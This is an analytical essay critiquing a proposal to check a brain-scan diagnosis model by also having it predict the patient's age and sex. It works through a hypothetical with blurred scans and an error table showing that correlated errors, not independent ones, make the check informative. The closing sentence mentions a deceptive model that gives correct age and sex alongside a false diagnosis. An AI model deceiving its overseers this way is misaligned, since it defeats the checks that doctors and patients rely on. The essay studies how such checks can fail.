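For these cases, Patil and Heinrichs propose that a model diagnosing mental illness from a brain scan should also predict the patient's age and sex. They concede that the model could be wrong about everything at once, but argue that this is very unlikely if the predictions are "somewhat independent of each other".

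Checking the predictions of age and sex adds information about the diagnosis only if the model's errors tend to occur together, so independence is the wrong condition. Suppose the model gets each of the three predictions wrong 10% of the time, independently. It then gets all three wrong only once in a thousand cases. But the doctor wants to know how often the diagnosis is wrong when age and sex are right, and that is still 10%.

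They might, since Patil and Heinrichs want one network to make all the predictions from the same internal representation of the scan. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 are blurred. On a blurred scan, the model gets the diagnosis wrong half the time and the sex wrong half the time. On a clear scan, the rates are 5% and 2%. Within each group, the two kinds of error are independent.

| What the doctor knows | Chance that the diagnosis is wrong |
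|---|---|
| Nothing about the other predictions | 9.5% |
| The model got the sex right | 7.4% |
| The model got the sex wrong | 38% |

A wrong diagnosis is about four times as likely as usual when the model gets the patient's sex wrong, but only about a fifth less likely when it gets the sex right. In this example, the model predicts sex correctly in most of the cases it misdiagnoses, and many of those cases have clear scans on which it misjudged the illness.

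Patil and Heinrichs also hope that predicting sex would protect against biased diagnoses. But a correct prediction seems to show that the network has information about sex which it could use in the diagnosis. They also suggest training the network so that it can do no better than chance at predicting a property the diagnosis should not depend on, which fits this aim better.

A hospital could test the premise by measuring how often the errors coincide in past patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. Patil and Heinrichs suggest training a second model on such records to estimate confidence in each new diagnosis. The estimate would be accurate on average for similar patients and scanners. It would not help against a deceptive model, which could give the right age and sex with a false diagnosis.
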